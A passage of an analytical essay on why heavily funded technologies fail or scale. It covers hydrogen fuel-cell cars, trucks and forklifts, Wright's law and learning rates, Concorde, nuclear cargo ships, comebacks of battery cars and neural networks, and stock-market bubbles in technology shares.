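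The efficiency gap between fuel-cell and battery cars is smaller when the hydrogen is made from natural gas. From 100 kWh of gas, about 32 kWh reaches the wheels of a fuel-cell car, compared with about 41 kWh for a battery car charged by an efficient gas-fired power station.

Advocates of hydrogen reply that efficiency matters little when electricity is nearly free, as it can be on windy nights. The argument has some merit, because hydrogen is easier than electricity to store for months. But battery owners can also charge on windy nights, and an electrolyser that runs only six hours a day makes a quarter as much hydrogen as one that never stops, so its owner must recover the same fixed cost from less hydrogen.

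### What drivers pay

California has the best public records on hydrogen prices. Dwedari and Acharya (2025), in *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126*, give an average price of $35.47 a kilogram in the second quarter of 2025, more than double the $14.95 of three years earlier. They calculate that this equals petrol at $14.40 a gallon, even after allowing for the fuel-cell car's better efficiency. The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *Costa Mesa Harbor* (2026) listed a price of $29.99 at a Costa Mesa station in June 2026 and warned drivers that stations with a single pump were out of service.

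With hydrogen at $29.99 a kilogram, driving a Mirai 100 kilometres costs $26. A battery car covers the same distance for about $6 on home electricity at 33 cents a kWh, or about $10 at a public fast charger at 55 cents. Hydrogen would have to fall to about $7 a kilogram to match home charging. Even at an industrial price of 10 cents a kWh, the electricity needed to make and deliver a kilogram costs $5.70, which leaves little more than a dollar for equipment and staff.

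To help with fuel costs, Toyota has given American buyers up to $15,000 of hydrogen with a new Mirai. The full $15,000 would have covered about 115,000 kilometres of driving at 2022 prices, but less than 50,000 at 2025 prices.

Hydrogen is much cheaper in South Korea than in California, at roughly 10,000 won ($7) a kilogram. Driving 100 kilometres there costs about $6 in a fuel-cell car and $4 in a battery car. Subsidies can also cut the Nexo's price from about 76 million won to 39 million (about $27,000). Despite a good local car, cheap fuel and subsidies worth almost half the price, Koreans still bought about thirty electric cars for every fuel-cell vehicle in 2025. High prices in California therefore explain only part of the poor sales.

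Electric cars have had subsidies too. The United States ended its tax credits in September 2025, and electric-car sales in the next quarter were 45 per cent lower than a year earlier. But electric cars still made up 6 to 7 per cent of American car sales that quarter, and in China 70 per cent of the battery cars sold in 2025 cost less than the average conventional car, according to the IEA. No large group of buyers has yet chosen fuel-cell cars without a subsidy.

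### Who should move first?

A hydrogen station needs compressors, high-pressure storage and equipment that chills the gas, so it costs far more than a row of petrol pumps. 32cars.ru (2026), a Russian car site, puts the cost of a station in Japan at about 500 million yen, or $3.3 million.

Suppose an owner borrows that sum at 5 per cent and repays it over ten years, at $427,000 a year. If upkeep and staff cost another $300,000 a year and the owner makes $5 on each kilogram, the station breaks even at about 145,000 kilograms a year. Californian officials assume that each car uses 0.7 kilograms a day, so the station needs about 570 regular customers. In 2025 California had 14,128 fuel-cell cars and 50 working stations, or about 280 cars per station. With half the customers it needs, a station breaks even only if the owner makes $10 a kilogram instead of $5. That raises the price at the pump,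 so drivers use their cars less or give them up.

One station is of little use to drivers, who need fuel near home, near work and on the way to other cities. A 2013 California law set out to fund at least 100 stations. At $3.3 million each, those would cost $330 million and need about 57,000 cars to break even. A company that builds the first few stations gets few customers until others build the rest, and a person who buys one of the first cars may have nowhere to fill it, so station builders and car buyers would each be better off waiting for the other.

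Battery cars avoid most of this because their first buyers already have electricity at home. Ten hours on an ordinary European socket adds about 23 kWh, enough for more than 120 kilometres. Long journeys still require public chargers, but companies can add them gradually as more people buy the cars.

Hydrogen cars should suit people who can't easily charge an electric car at home, but they have sold poorly even in Japan, where many people live in apartments with little private parking. The IEA gives this lack of parking as one reason for Japan's weak electric-car sales, yet electric cars still outsold fuel-cell vehicles there by more than 200 to one in 2025. Japan had 149 hydrogen stations instead of a planned 320, and about 70 per cent of them closed by 5 p.m., 32cars.ru reports.

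California tried to break the deadlock by paying for stations first, and had committed $174 million by 2025. Dwedari and Acharya found that the network could have served 58,900 cars if every station worked, over four times as many as the state had. But the number of registered cars fell that year for the first time. Over the year to June 2025, stations were available only 63 per cent of the time, and San Francisco had none. The fall in registrations looks like strong evidence that stations alone do not attract buyers, but supporters of hydrogen can fairly object that service this poor would deter most buyers of petrol cars too.

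### Closures and withdrawals

Shell closed seven hydrogen stations in California in February 2024 and abandoned plans for 50 more. Other companies blamed closures on hydrogen shortages, but an analyst at S&P Global (2024) said supply was available and demand had grown too slowly for stations to recover their costs. In 2025, stations in Irvine, Santa Monica and Del Mar closed permanently, and the Japanese gas company Iwatani dropped 11 stations that the state had agreed to help fund. California offered $10 million for new stations in Sacramento and San Francisco but received no proposals.

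In February 2026 a hydrogen trailer exploded in Colton, California, killing one person. Deliveries stopped, and at one point only nine stations in the state were open. CBS News (2026) found drivers towing or pushing their cars to a station in Los Angeles, where the operator was rationing fuel. By April, 21 stations had reopened.

The IEA reports that Europe ended 2025 with fewer than 170 hydrogen stations, down from the year before. European Union rules require stations at regular intervals along main roads and in large cities, and the hydrogen industry estimates that meeting them would take 400 to 500 stations. The rules were based on the assumption that Europe would have more than 300,000 fuel-cell vehicles by 2030, or at least 600 for each station, close to the break-even number above. At the 2025 sales rate, reaching that total would take more than 500 years. Worldwide, the number of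 stations still grew by about 10 per cent in 2025, to more than 1,300, mainly because of growth in China and South Korea.

Several carmakers have also left the market. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, ended its hydrogen programme in July 2025. Honda and General Motors decided in January 2026 to stop making fuel cells together in the United States, and the IEA expects this to end production of Honda's only fuel-cell car.

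Toyota, Hyundai and BMW are continuing with hydrogen cars. Toyota will sell a 2027 Mirai despite poor sales, partly to collect data for commercial vehicles (Heptinstall, 2026, in *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?*). BMW plans to launch a hydrogen X5 in 2028 and has begun preparing its factories (Salisbury, 2026, in *BMW iX5 Hydrogen moves closer to series production*). Neither Toyota nor BMW is relying heavily on hydrogen cars alone. Fuel-cell vehicles made up 0.03 per cent of Toyota's sales of electrified vehicles in 2025, and BMW will also sell the X5 with several other kinds of engine.

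Competition from battery cars is the most convincing explanation, and Grube and Sander also call it the main reason for the slowdown. Expensive hydrogen and broken stations seriously hurt sales in California, but sales were also small in countries where both problems were milder. As batteries became cheaper and lighter, hydrogen cars lost their original advantages over battery cars. Some carmakers now advertise charging times of under ten minutes, although fewer than 5 per cent of the electric cars on the road can use the fastest chargers.

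### Trucks and buses

Defenders of hydrogen say that cars were the wrong place to start. Hydrogen Europe, the industry's trade association, argues in *The need for a combined approach to zero-emission transport* that batteries and hydrogen are complementary and that Europe will need both to replace all its petrol and diesel vehicles.

The strongest case for hydrogen fuel cells is in long-distance trucks. A loaded 40-tonne truck uses about 1.25 kWh per kilometre, so driving 800 kilometres without stopping needs a battery of about 1,000 kWh, which weighs nearly six tonnes. Hydrogen tanks and a fuel cell for the same trip weigh about two tonnes, so the truck can carry about four tonnes more freight. Trucks also follow regular routes, so a few busy stations could serve many of them.

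But European drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. By then, a battery truck has covered about 360 kilometres and used 450 kWh, which a 600-kilowatt charger can replace during the break. The truck can therefore manage with a battery of about 600 kWh, which weighs three and a half tonnes, and hydrogen's weight advantage shrinks to about a tonne and a half. Companies are still testing chargers this powerful, so trucks on most roads can't yet rely on them.

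Fuel costs favour batteries here too. A fuel-cell truck uses about 8 kilograms of hydrogen per 100 kilometres. China wants to bring the price of hydrogen below $3.50 a kilogram, but even at $3.50 the fuel for that distance would cost $28. A battery truck would need about 140 kWh from the charger, which would cost about $17 at 12 cents a kWh. Hydrogen would match this only at about $2.10 a kilogram, which is China's target for a few favoured regions.

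Fuel-cell trucks looked promising until recently. The world's fleet grew more than fivefold in the three years to the end of 2025, with over 95 per cent of it in China. But *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge* (Bergenson, 2026) reports that sales in the first half of 2026 fell 55 per cent from a year earlier, to about 530, while battery truck sales rose 75 per cent to nearly 158,000. Some of the fall was due to timing, because Chinese buyers had ordered early, in late 2025, expecting subsidies to change. It also shows how much the market depends on public money. In the United States, operators put one new fuel-cell truck into service in the second half of 2025, according to CCJ's *Vocational vehicles and 'spark spread' drive zero-emission trucking momentum*.

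Buses return to the same depot each night, so one hydrogen station can serve a whole fleet. About 15,000 fuel-cell buses were in use at the end of 2025, twice as many as three years earlier, mostly in China and South Korea. But Aberdeen, Liverpool and Dijon abandoned them after trouble with stations or suppliers. The IEA finds that fuel-cell buses usually cost more to buy and run than battery buses, though fuel cells may suit intercity coaches, which travel far and need steady heating.

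The IEA expects the number of fuel-cell vehicles to almost triple by 2030, mainly because of policy in China and South Korea. China's new programme offers up to 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) to raise its fleet from 47,000 to 100,000, or about $21,000 for each additional vehicle. Daimler Truck plans customer trials of a new model, and Toyota will test fuel-cell trucks with the Swedish truckmaker Scania (Vimal, 2026, in *Toyota and Scania partner to trial hydrogen fuel cell trucks*). If these trucks sell after the subsidies end, fuel cells will have found a real market, but only after an expensive attempt to sell them in cars.

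### Forklifts

Hydrogen vehicles have come closest to surviving in a niche as forklifts. American warehouses have deployed more than 50,000 fuel-cell forklifts, many of them for Amazon and Walmart. A warehouse that runs day and night loses working time whenever it changes or recharges a battery, while a driver can refill a hydrogen tank in a few minutes. Exhaust fumes rule out diesel indoors. The warehouse also owns both the forklifts and the pump, so it can buy them together and knows how much hydrogen it will use.

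Even this niche has received federal tax credits, and its main supplier, Plug Power, had never reported an annual profit as of the end of 2024. Lithium batteries that charge during workers' breaks now compete for the same warehouses.

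## What was different about the technologies that did scale?

Lithium batteries have become cheap enough to compete with hydrogen even in a warehouse. The average battery pack cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research company BloombergNEF. At the 2010 price, a 60 kWh pack for a family car would have cost about $88,000. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* reports that packs for electric vehicles averaged $104 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, so the same pack now costs about $6,200. Marine reactors and supersonic airliners never got cheaper like this, partly because nobody built many of them.

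### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. Each time the total number built doubled, the cost of one more aeroplane fell by about the same percentage. In symbols:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how fast costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 per cent means b is about 0.32.

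Forecasters often assume a learning rate of 20 per cent. Haas (2022) found a fairly stable rate of about 20 per cent for solar panels, and Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, cites estimates of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries. The table gives the cost of the latest unit as a share of the first unit's cost.

| Learning rate | 4th unit | 20th unit | Millionth unit |
|---|---|---|---|
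| 5% | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 10% | 81% | 63% | 12% |
| 20% | 64% | 38% | 1% |

Only four nuclear cargo ships ever sailed. If each doubling of output cut the unit cost by 20 per cent, the fourth of four identical reactors would have cost 64 per cent as much as the first, and the last of twenty identical Concordes 38 per cent as much. A battery consists of many cells, and a factory that makes 35 gigawatt-hours of small cylindrical cells a year finishes a million in about four hours. The table's figure of 1 per cent for the millionth cell is only a rough guide, because the first unit is usually a handmade prototype whose cost depends on what its makers count.

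The builders of the ships and Concorde learned even less than the table implies. Four countries each built one ship to its own design, so each ship was more or less the first of its kind. *Sevmorput* was a partial exception, because its reactor was closely related to those in Soviet icebreakers. Concorde's two prototypes were about ten metres shorter than the aircraft that airlines flew, so experience with them carried over only partly. Long gaps between units also slow learning. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that a nuclear power station can take ten years from feasibility study to start-up, so engineers may wait that long to find out whether a new idea works.

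Some technologies hardly get cheaper as more units are built. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of what fusion power might cost, reports past learning rates (the fall in cost with each doubling of the total number built) of 2 to 15 per cent for ordinary nuclear power stations, depending on the country and the design, and cost increases in some cases. At 2 per cent, the twentieth unit still costs 92 per cent as much as the first.

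### Does building more make things cheaper?

Wright's law describes a correlation, and the cause could run in either direction. Manufacturers learn to cut costs as they produce more, but lower prices also attract buyers, which leads manufacturers to produce more.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted several formulas to the early years of each technology's cost record and compared the resulting forecasts with the actual later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, was almost as accurate.

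Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because production usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose a product's cost falls 7 per cent a year while total production doubles every three years. After three years the cost is 80 per cent of what it was, so the same history also fits Wright's law with a learning rate of 20 per cent. If a subsidy then made production double every 18 months, costs would fall twice as fast under Wright's law but no faster under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which law was right because their data contained too few technologies whose production had grown unevenly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecasts go wrong, the other's usually do too.

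This matters for Concorde and for hydrogen, whose supporters argued that early losses would lead to lower costs later. The 62 technologies are poor evidence for that argument because they are mostly survivors. A technology needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures to be included. Airlines received their Concordes over about five years, so neither Concorde nor a nuclear cargo ship could have qualified. Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much in their cases.

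*Metric Selection Bias* similarly objects to judging progress by famous measures, such as the number of transistors on a chip, because those measures tend to come from the fields that did best. The database includes many ordinary products, such as refined sugar, so it isn't limited to great successes. The database can help a forecaster estimate how fast a product's costs will fall if people keep buying it, but it can't help predict whether people will keep buying it.

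Cost forecasts are imprecise even for technologies that scaled. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kWh in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### Unit size and complexity

A billion dollars buys part of a nuclear power station or about ten million solar panels at $100 each. Panel makers therefore move along Wright's curve much faster, even if both industries have the same learning rate.

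Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found that small technologies also tend to have higher learning rates. They compared energy technologies by the size and price of a single unit, and those with cheaper units generally took less time to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of their market. In a sample of 350 electricity projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants tended to have worse cost overruns. Larger wind farms tended to have smaller overruns, as did larger solar farms, which are mostly many copies of a small one.

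These relationships are fairly weak. Unit price accounts for 22 per cent of the variation in how quickly the technologies spread, and unit size accounts for 33 per cent of the variation in learning rates. A chart of 41 technologies by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, shows a trend in the same direction.

Building bigger can also save money. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. A learning rate based on total capacity mixes that saving with the benefit of practice, so they also calculated rates based on the number of units and found that small technologies still had higher learning rates.

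In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) consider a technology's design complexity and how much it must be customized for each customer, as well as its size. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies, twelve of them according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). Standard products with simple designs, such as solar panels, had the highest learning rates.

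Schmidt's test of complexity is to change one component and see how many others have to change with it. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, he told Roberts that a phone needs little other redesign to take a bigger battery, but a wind turbine may fall apart if its blades are lengthened. Concorde did badly on this test, as the knock-on effects of its larger wheels showed.

The manufacturing process, on the other hand, should not be too simple. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, whereas a solar panel takes hundreds, and manufacturers cut costs by slicing the silicon thinner and wasting less of it.

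Customisation was the main problem for expert systems. A bank could not use rules written for a factory, whereas a solar panel is the same in India as in Switzerland. Nuclear ships were complex, and they were also partly customised because each port had its own conditions. Fuel-cell cars fit the pattern least well. They are no more complex than many products that have sold well, and a Mirai sold in Japan is much the same as one sold in California.

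Malhotra calls the scheme a heuristic, which seems right because he and Schmidt already knew the learning rates when they sorted the technologies. They also call for more systematic ways to measure both qualities. *Apples to Apples to Atoms*, from the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, finds an exception among nuclear technologies: gas-cooled reactors did get cheaper with experience in several countries. This finding is compatible with the scheme because the institute describes these reactors as simpler than others.

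A better test is to predict the outcome before anyone knows it. Tang et al. have done this for fusion power, which nobody yet sells. They predict a learning rate of only 2 to 8 per cent, based on the size, complexity and customisation of the planned plants.

### Increasing returns and prior experience

A product that sells widely becomes cheaper to make. It also attracts repairers, trained staff and suppliers of accessories, which make it more useful to the next buyer. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

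The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how increasing returns can decide a contest between two technologies. In a version with invented numbers, half of all drivers prefer petrol cars by $1,000, half prefer battery cars by the same amount, and they buy in random order. Each car sold makes its type worth $10 more to later buyers, because another mechanic learns to repair it or another shop stocks the parts. If petrol cars get more than 100 sales ahead, they gain over $1,000 in extra value, and from then on every driver buys petrol, including those who would rather have a battery car.

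Chance alone will eventually give one side that lead, after about 10,000 sales on average, even if neither car is better. Arthur's examples included the light-water reactor. The Navy developed it for submarines, and American power companies later adopted it, although some engineers thought other designs were more promising.

Increasing returns help to explain the difficulties of hydrogen cars, because every battery car sold makes it more worthwhile to build chargers and battery factories. Issues in Science and Technology's *Unlocking Clean Energy* similarly observes that mature technologies keep improving as people use them, so newcomers start at a disadvantage. But increasing returns explain little about Concorde. Another airline with Concordes might have shared some spare parts with British Airways, but each seat would still have needed several times as much fuel as a seat on a 747. A lead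 also doesn't always last. Petrol cars were far ahead of battery cars for about a century, but buyers switched once batteries improved. The leader's advantage eventually stops growing, because the thousandth filling station in a country helps drivers much less than the tenth.

Prior experience is also central to a rule that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2018, the month his company Rethink Robotics closed. Brooks argued that a technology nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory is a long way off, and one that exists only as prototypes is still distant. If people have already used versions of it on a large scale and it needs only gradual refinement, it may arrive fairly soon. He considered electric cars relatively easy because carmakers had over a century of experience with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers, and the roads, insurance and driving licences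 already existed. His hard cases included fusion reactors and Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in low-pressure tubes. Climateer Invest's *Place Your Bets* (2019) reprints part of the article.

Brooks's rule works well for the nuclear bomber, which never reached a working prototype, but less well for commercial failures. Concorde's makers had decades of experience with airliners, and air forces routinely flew supersonic fighters. *Savannah* combined an ordinary hull with a type of reactor the Navy already used. A forecaster who applied only the part of the rule about experience might have approved both. Brooks adds that products nobody wants will go unsold, but his rule gives no way to identify such products in advance.

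### The rivals that won

The 747 was as large and complex as Concorde, and Boeing borrowed so heavily to build it that the company nearly went bankrupt. Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take most long-distance passengers, so it designed the 747 to be usable for freight as well, putting the cockpit above the main deck to leave room for a cargo door in the nose. Boeing built 1,574 of them. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the last would have cost about 9 per cent as much as the first, although Boeing redesigned the aircraft several times, so the real saving was probably smaller. The 747's size also made it cheaper per seat from the start, before any savings from learning.

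The container ship, the nuclear cargo ship's main rival, won by saving money on loading rather than fuel. In April 1956 a converted tanker called *Ideal X* carried 58 containers from Newark to Houston. Loading loose cargo by hand then cost nearly $6 a ton, and the ship's owner put the cost with containers at about 16 cents. For a ship carrying *Savannah*'s 8,500 tons of freight, that saves about $48,000 per loading, or about $580,000 a year for six voyages with a full load each way. An oil-fired rival of *Savannah* burned about $340,000 worth of fuel a year at late-1960s prices. Even if the reactor and its uranium had been free, nuclear power would have saved less than containers did, though containers required new cranes and different ships.

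Container lines also tried faster ships. In the early 1970s the American company Sea-Land bought eight oil-fired ones that could do 33 knots. The oil shocks made them too expensive to run, and Sea-Land sold all eight to the US Navy. Reactors would have suited ships like these better than they suited *Savannah*, but most shippers were content with slower ships, and large diesel ones took over the trade.

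Lisp machines lost to general-purpose workstations, which engineers, banks and universities bought. The spreadsheet was a less obvious rival to expert-system software. Like an expert-system shell, a spreadsheet starts empty, and someone has to fill it with knowledge about a business, but an accountant can do that alone in an afternoon. Lotus, which sold the spreadsheet 1-2-3 for $495, took in $53 million in 1983, the program's first year on sale. Sales of all expert systems totaled $74 million in 1985.

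Lithium batteries had customers willing to pay high prices long before carmakers could afford them. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and they were used in video cameras, phones and laptops. Even at the 2010 price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, a 50 watt-hour laptop battery cost only about $74. The buyer of a $1,000 laptop would readily pay that, but $88,000 for a car battery was out of the question, so laptop buyers paid for much of the early learning. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) explains that learning lowers the cost of battery packs globally, because the savings come from factories and do not depend on where the customer lives. A hydrogen station in California, by contrast, does little for a driver in Germany.

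Falling prices can overstate how much manufacturers have learned. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes part of that year's fall to fierce competition among Chinese makers with too much capacity. In 2026 the average pack price rose 5 per cent in real terms, to $117, the second rise since the survey began in 2010. Kothari attributes the rise to tariffs and to demand for batteries that store electricity for the grid. But the price is still 92 per cent below its 2010 level (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026), and thin profits can't explain a fall that large.

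### Technologies that came back

Concorde and the 747 were different machines, so many things could explain why only the 747 scaled. Some technologies failed at first and later succeeded, and in those cases it is easier to see what changed.

In 1900 American manufacturers made about 4,200 cars, of which 1,575 were electric, 936 ran on petrol and the rest ran on steam. Electric cars were quiet, and their drivers did not have to turn a heavy crank to start them. But they were slow and could not go far, and most homes had no electricity to charge them. The cost of Ford's Model T, a petrol car launched in 1908, followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). By 1912 a petrol car cost about $650 and an electric roadster about $1,750. Cadillac introduced an electric starter that year, which did away with the crank.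 Electric cars had almost vanished by the 1930s.

Carmakers tried electric cars again in the 1990s, under pressure from California's rules. By then nearly every American home had electricity, and good roads were widespread. General Motors built 1,117 of its EV1, which was fast and well liked, and leased them to drivers. The first version had lead-acid batteries and a range of well under 100 miles. The company ended the programme and crushed most of the cars.

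The EV1 suggests that the battery was the decisive obstacle for electric cars, since the car failed despite home electricity, good roads and government pressure. Lithium cells later stored about five times as much energy per kilogram, and laptop makers had already brought down their price. Tesla's first car, the Roadster of 2008, used nearly 7,000 cells of the kind found in laptops and cost about $100,000. Better batteries were not the only cause of the revival, because subsidies in China, Europe and the United States then paid for much of the growth, but fuel-cell cars were also subsidized and did not scale.

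Neural networks fell from favour twice. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns. It multiplied each input by a number called a weight, added up the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such networks could not do. A network with a single layer of weights, for example, can't learn to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. To switch on for either input alone, each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold can't be negative, or the network would switch on with no input. The two weights together must therefore exceed the threshold too, so the network wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

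A network with more layers can solve this problem, but researchers had no good way to train one. Funding and interest moved to symbolic AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it. Interest returned, then faded again in the 1990s because other methods were easier to train and often did better on the small sets of examples then available. Neural networks remained in niche use, reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

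The second comeback began with an image-recognition contest in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. They made some useful improvements to the design but still trained it with backpropagation. The larger changes came from outside the field. The internet had supplied millions of photographs, and the network ran on two graphics cards made for video games, which cost about $500 each.

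The obstacle was different each time. The perceptron had a mathematical limit that more funding could not remove without a change of design. In the 1990s the design was adequate, and researchers mainly lacked data and computing power. Few people in either period could tell which kind of obstacle they faced.

Battery cars and neural networks both came back after customers in unrelated markets had paid for the part each was missing. Laptop buyers paid for lithium cells, and video game players paid for graphics cards. These two examples may make a comeback look more likely than it is, because they are famous for having returned. Enthusiasts have tried for decades to revive passenger airships, which still carry very few people.

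### Scoring the cases

The table scores the four failures and their winning rivals on six factors that might explain the difference. A plus means the factor helped the technology spread, a minus means it got in the way, and ± marks a mixed case.

| Technology | Cost against the incumbent | Unit size | Infrastructure needed | Who paid | Side effects on others | Niche to grow from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
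| Nuclear cargo ships | − dearer | − large, one-off | − yard, port permits | − governments | − accident risk, waste | ± submarines, icebreakers |
| Concorde | − far dearer per seat | − large, complex | + existing airports | − governments | − noise, sonic boom | ± one rich route |
| Expert systems | ± cheaper for a few tasks | ± small but customised | − trained rule writers | ± companies, governments | + few | ± tasks with clear rules |
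| Fuel-cell cars | − dearer to run | + small, standard | − hydrogen stations | ± carmakers, governments | + clean exhaust | ± forklifts |
| Wide-body jets | + cheaper per seat | − large, complex | + existing airports | + Boeing, airlines | ± noise | + busy long routes |
| Diesel container ships | + far cheaper to load | − large | − cranes, new ports | ± shipping lines, ports | − dockers' jobs, smoke | + American coastal trade |
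| Workstations | + more work per dollar | + small, standard | + ordinary offices | + customers | + few | + engineers |
| Battery cars | ± dearer, then often cheaper | + many small cells | ± home sockets, then chargers | ± carmakers, governments | + no exhaust | + laptops, sports cars |

Six factors with three possible scores allow 729 combinations, so eight cases can't establish which factors matter. In the earlier comparisons, cost best separates the successes from the failures, since no failure scored a plus on it and no success scored a minus.

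Solar panels are an exception to the rule about cost. Schmidt told Roberts that they were the most expensive way to make electricity until about a decade before the interview, by which time German and Spanish subsidies had already helped create a mass market. A high price is less of a handicap if it is falling quickly. XCON was the opposite exception, because it saved its owner money but most companies could not copy its success.

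Small unit size does not reliably predict which technologies scale. The 747 and the container ship scaled despite being enormous. The Mirai's fuel-cell stack consists of small, identical cells, and that repetition should favour learning, but Toyota never sold enough cars to benefit much from it.

How much infrastructure the first customer needs seems to matter more than whether a technology needs new infrastructure at all. Container shipping succeeded even though it needed new infrastructure, while Concorde failed despite using existing runways. A shipping line could equip two ports and make money on the route between them, whereas the driver of a hydrogen car needs a whole network of stations. Wilson and colleagues draw a similar contrast between sending hydrogen through gas pipes, which requires a large change to the whole system, and adding electric chargers a few at a time.

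Government money helped solar panels succeed, and the Picturephone failed despite private funding. The "who paid" column may also show an effect of a technology's commercial prospects rather than a cause of its success or failure. Companies readily fund technologies that look profitable, so governments often fund the others.

Harm to other people is a poor predictor of whether a technology will scale, too. Cars spread all over the world even though road traffic kills more than a million people a year, while expert systems failed commercially despite harming almost nobody. Side effects seem to stop a technology mainly when the people who suffer them can block it, as residents and governments under Concorde's flight paths could.

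The column on niches separates the cases perfectly, which is a reason to suspect hindsight. Laptops count as a niche to grow from because battery cars did grow out of that market. In 1960, nuclear submarines would have looked just as promising. The US Navy was ordering reactors by the dozen and training crews, and its reactor design did spread to power stations on land. But the Navy would pay almost any price for endurance under water, so its suppliers had little reason to develop a reactor that a freight company could afford.

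## How often do heavily funded technologies fail?

Nobody seems to have listed a period's heavily funded technologies in advance and then counted how many failed commercially. Researchers and journalists have counted related things, such as technology shares that boomed and crashed, fashionable technologies that faded, and growth forecasts that missed. The counts that come closest to measuring commercial failure suggest that it is common, perhaps as common as success, but their margins of error are very wide.

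### Bubbles in technology shares

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the economists Goldfarb and Kirsch try to explain why some inventions set off stock-market bubbles. Most earlier studies had looked only at famous bubbles, an approach they compare to studying the diet of winning racehorses without checking what the losers ate.

They therefore chose 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not a bubble followed. They took the list from research on "long waves", decades-long swings in economic growth that some economists attribute to new technology. For each innovation, they studied share prices, newspaper coverage and how unsure people were about who would make money from it.

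Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and sharp fall in share prices a boom and bust. They call it a bubble only if exciting stories about the technology were circulating and many inexperienced investors were buying shares. Radio clearly qualifies. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Aeroplanes and transistors also had bubbles, while lasers, the refrigerant freon and FM radio became big businesses without one, according to a *Wired* article by Brian Merchant quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*.

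Other cases are hard to classify. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for $100 face-value shares in Bell's telephone company. Within months, after Bell settled a dispute with its main rival, the last of these shares sold for $600. A successor company's shares doubled to $296 by March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884 and then partly recovered. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether this was a bubble, because investors may simply have been reacting to news about Bell's competitors and patents.

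Any count of bubbles depends on how researchers settle such cases and which innovations they include. Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2014), in *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles*, began with 16 innovations and tracked the share prices and dividends of the companies that sold them. In the version published in 2018, they widened the sample to 51 innovations and found bubbles in 73 per cent of them.

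Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- People can't tell how the technology will make money, or for whom.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on that one technology.
- A simple, exciting story persuades many people of the same future.
- Inexperienced investors are entering the market.

Easier access to shares probably explains much of why electric lighting attracted more speculation in London than in Cleveland, Ohio. Charles Brush lit a Cleveland square with twelve arc lamps in April 1879, but wealthy local businessmen financed his company, and outsiders could hardly buy the shares. The London stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and that May the shares of Brush's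 British company lost £600,000 of their value in three days. The lamps were the same in both cities, and crowds admired them in both. Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge that one pair of cities can't prove that access to shares made the difference.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's evidence for the conditions is partly circular, because their definition of a bubble also includes inexperienced investors and exciting stories. They fixed their framework before trying it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery, which is a fairer test. They also discuss technologies that they expected to produce bubbles but that never did. They argue that the conditions make a bubble more likely, not certain.

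A bubble in a technology's shares is a poor guide to whether the technology will fail commercially. Radio and electric lighting both spread after their shares crashed, although Goldfarb and Kirsch say the British crash helped keep London dark into the 1890s. In *The Bubble Triangle*, Quinn and Turner list railways, bicycles, cars and fibre optics among the useful technologies that had bubbles. Nuclear cargo ships and Concorde failed without a bubble. Governments paid for them, so the public had no pure-play shares to bid up.

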